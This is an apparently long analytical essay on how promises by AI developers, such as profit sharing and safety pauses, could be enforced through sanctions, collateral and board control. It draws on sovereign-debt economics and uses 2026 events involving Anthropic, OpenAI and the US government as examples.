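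Anthropic's delay, announced on November 30, was different because no incident prompted it. Amodei said the company had put off the start of pre-training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes this as a six-week delay to a release, but Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, and Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, make clear that Anthropic postponed training.

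Amodei separately disclosed that Anthropic had held back the general release of some new models until it could better detect misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of another model during testing. It was also moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security. Moving these employees is probably a better sign of seriousness than delaying the models, since Anthropic can't easily recover their time later.

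The six-week delay may cost Anthropic less than it seems. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. If the new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a week and the research recovers two of the six weeks, the delay would cost about $4 billion in sales, plus whatever customers Anthropic lost to competitors. That is far less than a promised share of a windfall.

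Shareholders did not seem to mind the pause. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. For a company worth about $1 trillion, that is a gain of around $70 billion. Investors may have thought that a safer model would sell better or that the delay made a disaster less likely. They may just as easily have been reacting to weekend rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, or to something that moved AI shares in general. One morning's trading is not enough evidence to tell these explanations apart.

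If investors reward restraint, companies can promise it more easily, but their motives become harder to judge. Even a developer that cared only about its share price would announce a six-week delay if it expected a 7 percent gain. Anthropic also had other reasons to look responsible that month, because former allies were criticising it in public and a newly elected Democratic majority in the House was planning to regulate AI. Amodei may still have been sincere, but the delay is weak evidence of what the company would do if restraint were unpopular with investors and hurt its business.

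Anthropic held back nine months after it had removed its promise to pause, and in its announcement it did not present the delay as required by the RSP. OpenAI likewise stopped in response to events. In both cases managers decided that waiting was worthwhile under the conditions of 2026, and they could decide otherwise under different conditions without breaking a promise.

Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would be more convincing than the original six-week delay, especially if competitors had released stronger models by then and Anthropic's shares were falling. Amodei also recommended that the law require developers to wait at least 60 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, though Anthropic's own trial lasts 14 days.

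## Trade sanctions and the withholding of chips, markets and services

A developer would probably lose much less from damage to its reputation than from making a large windfall payment. Enforcers could add to the penalty by withholding things the developer needs, such as chips, computing capacity or permission to sell its products. The closest equivalent in sovereign debt is a threat to the borrower's foreign trade. Economists have worked out how much money creditors can extract with such a threat, and have looked for evidence that creditors carry it out.

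### Bargaining over a debtor's trade

Bulow and Rogoff argued that a reputation for repayment can't support lending to small countries, so they needed another explanation for why governments repay. *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* (Bulow and Rogoff, 1989) proposes that governments repay mainly to protect their trade. Creditors can go to court in rich countries and lobby legislators there. A government that repudiates its debt then has to ship goods by roundabout routes to avoid seizure, and it loses the short-term credit that importers and exporters rely on.

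Carrying out the threat hurts both sides, because the country loses sales and the banks recover only part of what it loses. In the model, they therefore take turns making offers on how much the country will pay to ship its goods undisturbed. While they bargain, the goods sit in port losing value, and both sides wait for their money. Because each side can foresee how the other would answer every later offer, they settle at once. The banks never impose the sanction, but the threat of it still affects how much the country pays.

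If the country owes more than its creditors could ever extract, it pays the smallest of three amounts each year:

- *dV*, where *V* is what its yearly exports are worth on the world market and *d* is the fraction of that value it would lose to sanctions. The country won't pay more than this, because it could ship the goods anyway and accept the loss.
- *V* − *H*, where *H* is what the same goods are worth at home. If creditors demand more than this, the country keeps its goods.
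- *V* × *g*/(*g* + *b*), where *g* is the yearly rate at which waiting costs the government and *b* is the rate at which it costs the banks. Each rate adds that side's impatience for money to the speed at which the goods spoil.

Suppose a country exports goods worth $100 billion a year, which would be worth $30 billion at home, and sanctions would destroy 40 percent of its export revenue. The government discounts the future at 10 percent a year, the banks at 5 percent, and stored goods lose 5 percent of their value a year. Delay therefore reduces the value of the goods by 15 percent a year for the government and 10 percent for the banks. Sanctions would take $40 billion from the country, its gain from exporting is $70 billion, and the banks' greater patience would get them $60 billion in bargaining. The country pays the smallest of these amounts, $40 billion a year, whether it promised $100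 billion a year or $200 billion.

| Share of export revenue at risk from sanctions | Paid if it promised $30 billion | Paid if it promised $100 billion | Paid if it promised $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| 40 percent | $30 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| 80 percent | $30 billion | $60 billion | $60 billion |

Doubling the threat from 40 to 80 percent raises the payment only to $60 billion. If the banks asked for more, the government would do better to hold its goods in port, where the banks can't seize them, and make a counteroffer. An even harsher threat therefore wouldn't raise the payment above $60 billion.

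At 5 percent interest, payments of $40 billion a year are worth $800 billion. Lenders who understand this will lend no more than that, because any further debt is worthless to them. Forgiving a tenth of a much larger debt would also do little for the country, which was never going to pay that tenth.

Bargaining changes the earlier condition for keeping a promise. Under that condition, a developer that owes $100 billion a year and would lose only $50 billion by defaulting pays nothing. If it can bargain, it may pay up to $50 billion, because enforcers would rather have some money than carry out the threat.

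Bargaining can also leave the public with less than it was promised. Suppose a developer has promised to share $100 billion a year and would lose $150 billion a year in a complete cutoff. If the enforcers can bargain for only 60 percent of that loss, they will settle for $90 billion. Doubling the promised share would not increase the payment unless the enforcers also gained leverage.

### What happened to defaulters' trade

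Even a moderate threat can matter. Bulow and Rogoff calculated that in 1984, a disruption costing Argentina, Brazil and Mexico about 9 percent of the value of their trade would have hurt them more than paying 5 percent of their external debt each year. Peruvian officials put the cost of getting around sanctions at 10 to 15 percent of the value of Peru's trade.

Andrew Rose found in 2005 that after a government renegotiates its debts, its trade with creditor countries is about 8 percent a year lower than it would otherwise be, for around 15 years. But Sandleris (2016), in a survey of what defaults cost, notes that Rose did not settle why. Creditors might be punishing the debtor, but banks might also be withdrawing trade credit, or the crisis behind the default might be reducing the country's trade with everyone.

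If creditors punish defaulters through trade, a defaulter's trade should fall more with creditor countries than with others. Martinez and Sandleris (2011), in *Is it punishment?*, found that it didn't. A defaulter's total trade fell by about 3.2 percent a year for five years, or almost 16 percent altogether, but most of the decline was in trade with countries to which it owed nothing. They also found little evidence that the major creditor countries as a group punished defaulters. Sandleris adds that it is hard to name one case of substantial, open trade sanctions after any of the 385 defaults of the previous three decades.

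Bulow and Rogoff could fairly reply that creditors don't need to carry out a threat that works. But in their model the debtor and its creditors also agree immediately, whereas Panizza and colleagues report that the average default between 1970 and 1990 lasted about eight years. If governments could stay in default that long without creditors visibly interfering with their trade, the threat was probably weaker than Bulow and Rogoff believed.

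The evidence is better for harsher methods. Before the First World War, creditor countries sometimes sent warships or took over part of a defaulter's public finances, as the United States did with the Dominican Republic's customs revenue in 1905. *Supersanctions and sovereign debt repayment* (Mitchener and Weidenmier, 2010) studied such cases from 1870 to 1913. After a "supersanction", the country managed its budget better and spent no further time in default, and the estimated risk of default on its new bonds fell dramatically. *How Are Sovereign Debtors Punished?*, by the same two economists, used data on nearly 9,000 pairs of trading countries and found that trade fell significantly after a default only when creditors used gunboats.

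In the American Civil War, the Confederacy's gun contractors were a rare case of suppliers getting paid by withholding something vital. Weidenmier (2004), in *Gunboats, Reputation, and Sovereign Repayment*, describes how they cut off the Confederacy's trade credit over unpaid bills. The Confederate government issued cotton bonds in England, largely to pay them, and was still servicing the bonds in March 1865, weeks before its capital fell. But the bonds covered less than 2 percent of its spending, and Weidenmier concludes that trade sanctions can support only a small amount of lending.

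Tomz (2007) argues in *The Puzzle of Cooperation in International Debt* that creditors have not compelled repayment through military threats or trade sanctions. Most of the evidence suggests that ordinary trade threats are weak, but it doesn't rule out a strong effect when one side controls something the other can't do without. AI developers depend on several such things.

### What enforcers could withhold from a developer

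The times in this table are rough estimates for a developer that rents most of its computing power.

| What enforcers could withhold | Who controls it | How soon the developer would feel it | How long it would take to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for making advanced chips | ASML, and the Dutch and US governments | After a year or more, as chip production stops growing | Probably a decade or more |
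| Advanced chips | Designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Google; the manufacturer TSMC; the US and Taiwanese governments | Within months, as rivals expand | Months to change designer, many years to replace TSMC |
| Cloud capacity | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other owners of data centres | At once | One to three years to build its own |
| Electricity and building permits | Utilities, and local and national governments | At once for power, later for permits | One to several years, partly with its own generators |
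| Access to large markets | The US government, the EU and other governments | At once | Impossible to replace fully, though other customers could use the spare capacity |

Of the goods enforcers could withhold, chip-making machines are the hardest to replace, but a ban on them would be hard to limit to one developer. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only commercial supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. It sells them to manufacturers such as TSMC, which make chips for nearly every developer. A ban would therefore also hurt developers that had kept their promises. It would work slowly, because the machines and chips already in use would keep running.

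Cloud capacity is much easier to target, because a data centre owner can disconnect one customer without affecting the others. But Google already owns its data centres and designs its own chips, so no cloud provider can disconnect it, although it still relies on TSMC to make the chips. Other developers could afford to follow Google as they grow richer, and enforcers would then lose leverage at about the time the promised payments became large.

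Closing a developer's markets would hurt it less if it could use its own AI profitably, just as the country in Bulow and Rogoff's model can keep its goods at home. If the developer could earn $1 trillion a year by selling AI services and $800 billion by using the AI in its own businesses, enforcers could threaten it with a loss of only $200 billion a year, even if every country joined in. More capable AI would probably make in-house use more valuable. But the developer would still need customers for what it made, and a government could bar it from trading in financial markets or refuse to approve its drugs.

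### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government showed how much it could withhold on June 12, 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, notes that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers instead of trying to separate them by nationality.

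The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5, apparently because it had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. without specific details of the danger. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, known software flaws that other companies' models could also find, but it complied the same day.

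Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the order. On June 26, the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Paubox, an email security company, reports that Anthropic brought the models back with new safeguards against attempts to bypass their restrictions.

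The suspension probably cost Anthropic less than $2 billion in sales. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a company projection of $10.9 billion in revenue for the second quarter, or about $120 million a day. Eighteen days at that rate come to about $2.2 billion, but customers could still use Anthropic's other models. Sales also kept growing. By July their annual rate was above $65 billion, compared with about $9 billion when the year began, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*.

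A long ban would have been far more expensive, particularly with an IPO approaching. During the ban, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated that in a bad case Anthropic would be worth about $627 billion 90 days later. After the government lifted the ban, FutureSearch raised that figure to about $720 billion, while its median forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion. Its worst-case date for the IPO moved from April 2028 to 2027. These are one forecaster's estimates, but they suggest that the risk of a long ban was a bigger threat to investors than the sales already lost.

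Semafor also described the planned IPO as pressure on Anthropic to settle. In Bulow and Rogoff's terms, the company stood to lose from delay, which strengthened the government's bargaining position. A developer that already had a windfall would have no IPO to protect and could hold out longer.

The episode is strong evidence that in mid-2026 the US government could take a leading developer's best products off the market within hours, but weaker evidence that the government could collect a windfall payment. The government wanted better safeguards, which probably cost Anthropic little compared with a long ban. A demand for $100 billion a year would give a developer much more reason to resist, for instance by moving its staff and computers to another country before the payment fell due.

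### Europe's powers and suppliers' contracts

The European Commission gained comparable powers over access to the EU market on August 2, 2026, when it could begin enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can restrict a model there and fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's July rate of sales, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

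Such a fine would be too small to secure a windfall payment. A developer with profits of $1 trillion might have sales of $2 trillion, so the maximum fine would be $60 billion, less than the $100 billion a year it had promised. Exclusion from the EU market could cost it more. If it earned 15 percent of its profits there, it would lose $150 billion a year, minus whatever it could earn by selling the spare capacity elsewhere.

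But the Commission can use these powers only to enforce the AI Act, which doesn't require anyone to share profits. The Act is more useful for enforcing promises about safety. It requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose, so a developer that abandoned an important safeguard might also be breaking the law. To enforce a promise to share gains, the EU would need a new law that made keeping the promise a condition of selling there.

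Anthropic's suppliers have leverage over it through their contracts. SpaceX rents it computing capacity in two groups of data centres for $1.25 billion a month, under an agreement that runs to May 2029. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports, citing SpaceX's prospectus, that the agreement includes a right to cancel. SpaceX also owns a rival developer, xAI, so it could have its own reasons to cancel. PitchBook (2026), a research firm for investors, treated Anthropic's dependence on a few suppliers as a risk that would affect its share price.

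Zinner notes that five of the seven companies that bought shares privately alongside the IPO sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. These shares carry no general vote, so the suppliers' influence comes mainly from their contracts, which protect the suppliers' interests, for example by setting out what happens if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent.

A supplier with great leverage would also probably use it for its own benefit. If a chipmaker could credibly threaten a developer with a loss of $100 billion a year, it could demand higher prices for its chips. In Bulow and Rogoff's model, the country pays the same banks that threaten its trade. The public would benefit from a supplier's threat only if someone gave the supplier a reason to act on the public's behalf. A government could do this by requiring a licence for chip sales and refusing one for sales to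 any developer in default.

### Whether enforcers would carry out the threat

A threat to withhold something gives a developer a reason to pay only if it expects the enforcers to carry out the threat. The enforcers have their own credibility problem, because sanctions also hurt the people who use AI. By its own account, Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people when it withdrew the model. Greenberg Traurig warned businesses that such controls could affect internal tools and autonomous agents that send data to a restricted model, even if employees never use the model directly.

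Sanctions on a developer with a windfall could do much more damage to customers. If hospitals, banks and power companies depended on its systems, a government would come under pressure to end the dispute within days. As a rough illustration, if the developer loses 5 percent a year by waiting and the government loses 15 percent, the bargaining formula gives the government only 25 percent of what is at stake. It could then collect $37.5 billion from a threat worth $150 billion. Bulow and Rogoff find the same effect when interest rates rise, because banks become impatient to invest their money elsewhere and accept smaller payments.

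Governments can reduce this weakness by keeping alternative suppliers. Fortune reports that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. That made its threat to do without the company more believable. But a developer with a windfall might have no close rival for a government to switch to.

A government may also want the technology more than the payment. An army that thinks its enemies are catching up won't readily give up its best AI system to get the public a share of the profits. The developer could offer the government early access or a discount in exchange for not enforcing the promise.

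Bulow and Rogoff describe a related danger for taxpayers. If a debtor's trade is valuable enough to creditor countries, the debtor and its banks can hold out until those countries' governments contribute to a settlement. They quote a 1986 *Euromoney* article predicting that banks would be tougher on Mexico because the American taxpayer would provide whatever money the banks didn't. A developer might similarly agree to keep its promise only in return for tax breaks or cheap electricity. If it paid the public $100 billion and received $60 billion in public subsidies, the public's net gain would be $40 billion.

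Enforcers also have to leave the developer alone when it keeps its promise. In the model, the banks sign a binding contract not to interfere with the country's trade as long as it pays. Without that contract, the country would face sanctions even if it paid, so it would have no reason to pay. Anthropic had little such assurance in 2026. The Pentagon had blacklisted it for keeping its limits on military use, and three months later the Commerce Department suspended its best models based on what Anthropic says was only verbal evidence. A company that expects sanctions whether or not it keeps its promises will spend its money on protecting itself from them.

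Taxation may be a better tool than sanctions for the developer's home government. A government strong enough to shut the company down can probably also tax its windfall, which raises money without depriving anyone of the service. Other governments need sanctions more because most of the profits may be beyond the reach of their taxes. They could tax sales in their own markets, but the developer would stop selling there if the tax exceeded what it earned there. A developer's promise to share gains with the whole world therefore depends partly on whether its home government would enforce payments to foreigners.

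Other governments would have more power if they acted together, but coordination is difficult. If a market ban needs five governments and each independently has an 80 percent chance of joining, all five will join only about a third of the time. Chip sanctions can require less coordination, because a single country can cut off new supplies if it controls an essential step in advanced production. But that country would bear much of the cost in lost exports, and the payments it secured might go mostly to people elsewhere. Each government would prefer another to impose the sanctions, and one that refused to join could keep using the developer's best systems while the others went without.

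## Collateral and control placed in other hands

Sanctions on a developer could hurt its customers so badly that governments would hesitate to impose them. Collateral avoids part of this problem because the developer hands over something valuable while it still needs people to believe its promise. If it later breaks the promise, the holder only has to keep the asset.

### What makes a good hostage

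In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson compared posting collateral to the exchange of hostages kings once used to secure treaties. He considered a supplier that has to build special equipment for a single customer. Suppose the equipment costs $10 million and has no other use, making the goods costs another $5 million, and the agreed price is $15 million. If the customer's plans change and the goods become worth only $8 million to it, it will cancel, even though they are worth more than the $5 million needed to make them. The supplier foresees this and never builds the equipment.

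Now suppose the customer first hands over an asset worth $10 million, which it loses if it cancels. Taking the goods would leave it $7 million worse off and cancelling would leave it $10 million worse off, so it takes the goods. If the goods were worth only $3 million, taking them would leave it $12 million worse off, so it would cancel. Cancelling would then be sensible, because the goods would cost more to make than they are worth.

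A good hostage is something the giver values and cannot take back at will. It shouldn't appeal too much to the holder, who might otherwise provoke or invent a breach to keep it. In Williamson's example, a king who loves his two daughters equally does better to send the uglier one as a hostage.

*Commitments by Hostage Posting*, a survey of later research, describes how a hostage can also compensate the injured side and signal that the giver is trustworthy. Compensation is in tension with Williamson's advice, because the public's representatives may be tempted to claim an asset valuable enough to compensate the public well. A developer could reduce this danger by letting an independent panel that receives none of the money decide whether the developer has broken its promise.

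Some of a developer's most valuable assets would make bad collateral. Losing control of its best model's weights would greatly harm the developer, but whoever held them could secretly copy or use them. A government that held them would also have a strong reason to declare that the developer had broken its promise.

### What creditors can take after a default

Governments that issue bonds usually pledge no collateral, so after a default creditors have to look for assets to seize. In *Sovereign defaults in court*, Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein (2018) found 158 cases that creditors brought in American and British courts against 34 defaulting governments between 1976 and 2010. Fewer than a tenth of debt crises led to lawsuits in the 1980s and early 1990s, but about half did in later years. Hedge funds that buy defaulted debt cheaply and sue for its full value brought two-thirds of the newer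 cases.

In years when creditors were suing and trying to seize assets, governments' foreign borrowing fell almost to zero. Firms from the same countries could still borrow abroad, and the governments borrowed more at home. This suggests that the lawsuits, rather than general economic trouble, kept foreign lenders away.

The best-known case is Argentina's dispute with NML Capital, which belonged to the hedge fund Elliott Management. After Argentina defaulted in 2001, about 93 percent of its bondholders eventually accepted new bonds worth much less. NML refused and looked for Argentine property to seize. In 2012 it persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine navy training ship, but about two months later an international tribunal ordered Ghana to release it.

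After the seizure failed to make Argentina pay, a New York judge barred it from paying the holders of its new bonds unless it also paid NML and the other holdouts in full. The payments passed through a New York bank, which had to obey the order. Argentina defaulted again in 2014, although it had the money, and in 2016 it paid the holdouts more than $10 billion.

Benjamin Hébert and Jesse Schreger used the rulings in this case to measure what default costs a country's firms. Most defaults come with bad economic news, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. A judge's ruling changes the chance of default without such news, so they looked at share prices around the rulings. In *The Costs of Sovereign Default* (2017), they estimate that each 10-percentage-point rise in the probability of default reduced the value of Argentine shares by about 6 percent, even though the firms hadn't borrowed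 the money.

Fear of seizure may also keep a government paying. Venezuela paid its bondholders in full until mid-2017 despite shortages of food and medicine. Legal risk was the main reason, according to press reports cited by Schumacher and colleagues. The country exported oil by sea, where creditors could have intercepted it.

This is better evidence for the power of courts than the older literature offered, but the courts mostly worked by obstructing dealings between a government and its lenders. That would have little effect on a developer that no longer borrows. However, a company has no sovereign immunity, so a court in Germany could seize its German data centres and bank accounts. A developer that rents its computers would have less to seize, and it could copy its models elsewhere.

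### Revenue that passes through the lender's hands

Chinese state lenders have found a more reliable method, which is to secure loans with collateral. *How China Collateralizes* (Gelpern, Haddad and colleagues, 2025) identifies 620 such loans to public borrowers in 57 developing countries between 2000 and 2021. They were worth nearly $420 billion, almost half of what these lenders provided to such borrowers. Bulow and Rogoff had assumed in 1989 that creditors could generally seize only negligible assets from a government.

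In a typical case, a country's state oil company agrees to sell oil to a Chinese state company, and both agree that the buyer will pay into an account in China, often at the bank that made the loan. The bank can monitor the payments, limit withdrawals and take what it is owed. Accounts of this kind secure 79 percent of the lending by value. Cash is much easier to collect than ports or railways, which Chinese lenders rarely take as collateral, despite the popular belief that China seizes them when borrowers default.

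The sums are large for the borrowers. In 14 mostly poor, commodity-exporting countries, the balances in these accounts averaged more than 20 percent of what the government and its companies owed foreign creditors each year. Other lenders seldom ask for anything similar. *How China Lends*, an earlier study by several of the same researchers, compared 100 Chinese loan contracts, signed with 24 countries, with 142 contracts from other lenders, and found collateral provisions in only three of the 142.

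The method depends on revenue that already exists. Ghana backed a road-building programme with expected income from refined bauxite, and the income never came. Most Chinese lenders avoid this by using established exports unrelated to the project. Gelpern and colleagues leave open, for future research, whether secured loans default less often. They also worry that money locked in secret accounts is unavailable for other public spending.

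A developer could copy the arrangement. Many customers reach AI models through cloud platforms such as Amazon's and Google's, which collect the money and pass on the developer's share. If a developer irrevocably instructed a platform to send 5 percent of what it collected to an independent trustee, and the platform collected $400 billion a year, the trustee would receive $20 billion a year before the developer was paid. But the developer could avoid this by selling directly to those customers. China's lenders are safer because the oil buyer belongs to the same state as they do and has little reason to help the borrower avoid paying. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, so they would gain if it avoided paying.

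### Shares as collateral

Developers have mostly pledged shares. They can hand them over as the payment itself, or place them with a trustee who releases them to the public only if the developer misses a payment. How well the shares protect the public depends on who holds them, whether their value rises with the windfall, and whether the developer can make them worthless.

The value of a company's shares closely tracks the size of a windfall. Owners who forfeit a tenth of the shares lose roughly as much as they would by giving away a tenth of the profits every year, whether those profits are $10 billion or $1 trillion.

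Anthropic's fund is weak as collateral because Anthropic owns it, so the shares it holds have not passed into other hands. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the fund has 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the IPO price. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, is a separate body that owns its shares outright.

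A developer can strip the value from shares it has handed over, though this is harder than holding on to the shares in the first place. Suppose an independent fund holds 5 percent of a parent company that is about to earn $1 trillion a year, which gives the fund a claim on $50 billion of those earnings. The parent then moves its most profitable system to a new affiliate. It keeps 20 percent of the affiliate and sells the rest very cheaply to its founders and some favoured investors.

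| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Profits of the parent's own business | $1 trillion | $100 billion |
| Parent's share of the affiliate's $900 billion | None | $180 billion |
| Total profits belonging to the parent | $1 trillion | $280 billion |
| The fund's 5 percent | $50 billion | $14 billion |

The fund still owns 5 percent of the parent, as promised, and has lost $36 billion a year. It wouldn't lose anything if the affiliate paid a fair price for the system. But the parent would probably transfer it while it was still a research project, when nobody outside could say what it was worth.

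The fund's best protection is that other shareholders would lose too. If investors with 35 percent of the parent got no stake in the affiliate, they would together lose $252 billion a year and would certainly sue. The fund would be most at risk if the company offered every other shareholder a stake in the affiliate.

Lenders to ordinary companies have faced this tactic too. In 2016 the clothing retailer J.Crew used gaps in its loan agreement to move most of its US trademark rights, which it valued at $250 million, into a subsidiary that its lenders couldn't reach. Many lenders now insist on clauses that forbid such moves. A public fund could demand similar protection through a clause giving it the same percentage of any affiliate that received the developer's models, key staff or computing contracts.

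A fund may also wait a long time for income from its shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) sums up the company's plans in the heading "There Will Be No Dividends." Without dividends, the fund would have to sell shares to raise money. If investors suspected that the developer was moving its best business elsewhere, the share price would fall before the fund could sell.

### Cash, other securities and covenants

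Cash held by a trustee is the hardest collateral for a developer to strip of its value. A developer that would forfeit a $100 billion deposit by defaulting gains nothing by skipping one $100 billion payment. But it would still gain by skipping that payment every year, since it can lose the deposit only once. It would also have to make the deposit before it had a windfall, when it needs cash for computers. If the trustee earned 5 percent on the deposit and the developer could have earned 15 percent by investing the money itself, the deposit would cost the developer $10 billion a year.

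A cash bond may suit a safety promise better, because the gain from one early release is often limited. Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model until outside testers approve it, but would earn an extra $6 billion by releasing it six weeks early. A $10 billion bond would deter the early release if the chance of forfeiting the bond were above 60 percent. The bond would do little to stop a release that gave the developer a permanent lead, and no amount of money could repair the damage from a very dangerous one.

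A trustee could also hold securities that the developer doesn't control, such as shares in chipmakers, power companies and rival developers. These would probably gain value in an AI boom. But if the developer earned its windfall by beating its rivals, the rivals' shares would fall just when it owed the public most.

Another option is a security that pays according to a formula. In 2005 Argentina gave creditors one that paid out when its economy grew fast enough. In 2014 the government changed how it calculated growth. The revised figure for 2013 fell below the threshold, and Argentina paid nothing for that year. Investors sued, and in 2023 a London court found that Argentina owed them about €1.3 billion. A developer would be tempted to do the same with a security tied to its profits, unless someone independent calculated those profits.

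Covenants are promises in a financial contract about how a party will behave. A developer could agree to publish audited accounts, leave its charter unchanged and keep its best systems inside the group. Covenants are weak alone because they give nobody an asset to hold, but they can provide warning of a default and trigger the transfer of collateral.

| Form of collateral | Does it grow with the windfall? | How the developer could weaken it |
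|---|---|---|
| Shares in the developer | Yes | Moving business to an affiliate, or issuing new shares cheaply |
| A share of revenue, paid to a trustee | Yes | Steering customers to other ways of paying |
| A security tied to profits | Yes | Changing how it measures profits |
| Shares in other companies | Partly | Beating those companies in the market |
| A cash bond | No | Hardly at all, once it has paid |

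### Control as a substitute for payment

A company can give outsiders a say in its decisions, so that the people who choose whether to keep the promise are no longer the ones who gain by breaking it. A government can rarely offer its creditors the same arrangement.

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that European elites gave ordinary people the vote to make redistribution credible. They consider a country where the poor can sometimes threaten a revolution, for instance during an economic crisis. A promise by the rich to share more of their income doesn't calm the poor, who know that the rich will have no reason to keep paying once the threat has passed. Extending the vote calms them because it lets them decide on taxes even after they can no longer threaten a revolution.

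Whether a promise is enough depends, in this example, on how often the threat of revolution returns. Suppose a revolution would be worth 100 to the poor, the rich can afford to transfer 20 in any year when they feel threatened, and the poor value money in each year at 90 percent of its value the year before. If the threat returns every year, the transfers are worth 200 and the poor accept them. If it returns only one year in ten, the transfers are worth 38 and the poor revolt. If the poor had the vote, they might tax the rich by only 15, but they could do so every year, which would be worth 150, more than a revolution.

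This oddly implies that a constant threat makes sharing power less necessary. Acemoglu and Robinson think it helps explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist movement in Europe, built a welfare state well before it became a full democracy. Other economists doubt that fear was the main motive. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that much of Britain's elite wanted a wider electorate because it would make politicians spend more on public services and less on favours.

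In 2026, governments could still shut down AI developers' products, so developers had reason to offer something in return for being left alone. Like elites facing unrest, however, they faced a threat that might pass. By Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning, outsiders should therefore prefer lasting control to a promise of money.

The comparison is weaker once control has been transferred, because voters gained influence over a government that commanded the police, whereas an outsider on a company's board has a legal right that is useful only while courts uphold it and the staff cooperate. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, as it was entitled to do. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

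### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to give control to people with no financial interest in the company. At first the trust could choose one of five directors, and this would rise over time to a majority, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). By the time of the IPO it could elect four of seven directors, through a single "Class T" share with no claim on profits. Zinner reports that the trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

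The trust has been slow to use this power in full. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that in early October the trust had filled only three of its four seats, because it had not replaced a director who resigned in May. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and one elected by investors. Under the charter at that time, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have broken any tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

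The trustees have no financial reason to provoke a breach, which makes them good holders in Williamson's sense, but they also lose nothing if Anthropic breaks a promise. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's filing rules out any role for them in daily management or in setting strategy. If the directors they chose let a promise lapse, the trustees could enforce it only by finding out, disagreeing and replacing those directors.

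The seven co-founders hold the other large block of power. A single "Class F" share gives them a majority of the general stockholder vote, which decides who fills the three remaining board seats. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, works out that any four of the seven can direct the share. Lichtenberg explains that if no majority of them agrees, it votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. Issuing new stock can't dilute it, and it disappears only after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. A founder can leave the group by quitting, dying or selling too many shares, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

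Founders can give away up to 98 percent of their shares and keep their say over this vote. This could help Anthropic keep its promises, because people who control a company but own little of it have less to gain from a default. The founders own about 240 million ordinary shares each, or roughly 10 percent of the company together. If Anthropic withheld $10 billion it had promised to the public, they would have a claim on about $1 billion of it. Giving away 80 percent of their shares, as they have pledged, would reduce that to about $200 million. Until they do, they have both control and a larger incentive to default.

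How well the trust could resist the founders depends on who can change its powers. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published when the trust was new, described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. One such provision in an older charter, quoted in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, required 85 percent of the voting power. In the September 2026 charter, loops found no such provision and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

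The IPO appears to have given the override to insiders. After reading the filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The IPO created "Class E" shares for employees other than the co-founders. These shares have no claim on profits and carry votes on only a few matters. Before the IPO, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described them as tie-breakers on some issues.

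That protects the trust against outside investors who want more profit, which was the danger people worried about in 2023. It protects the public less well against Anthropic itself. If the founders wanted to drop a costly promise and the trust's directors refused, the employees would decide. Many of them joined for the company's mission, but many also own stock that would rise if Anthropic kept the money.

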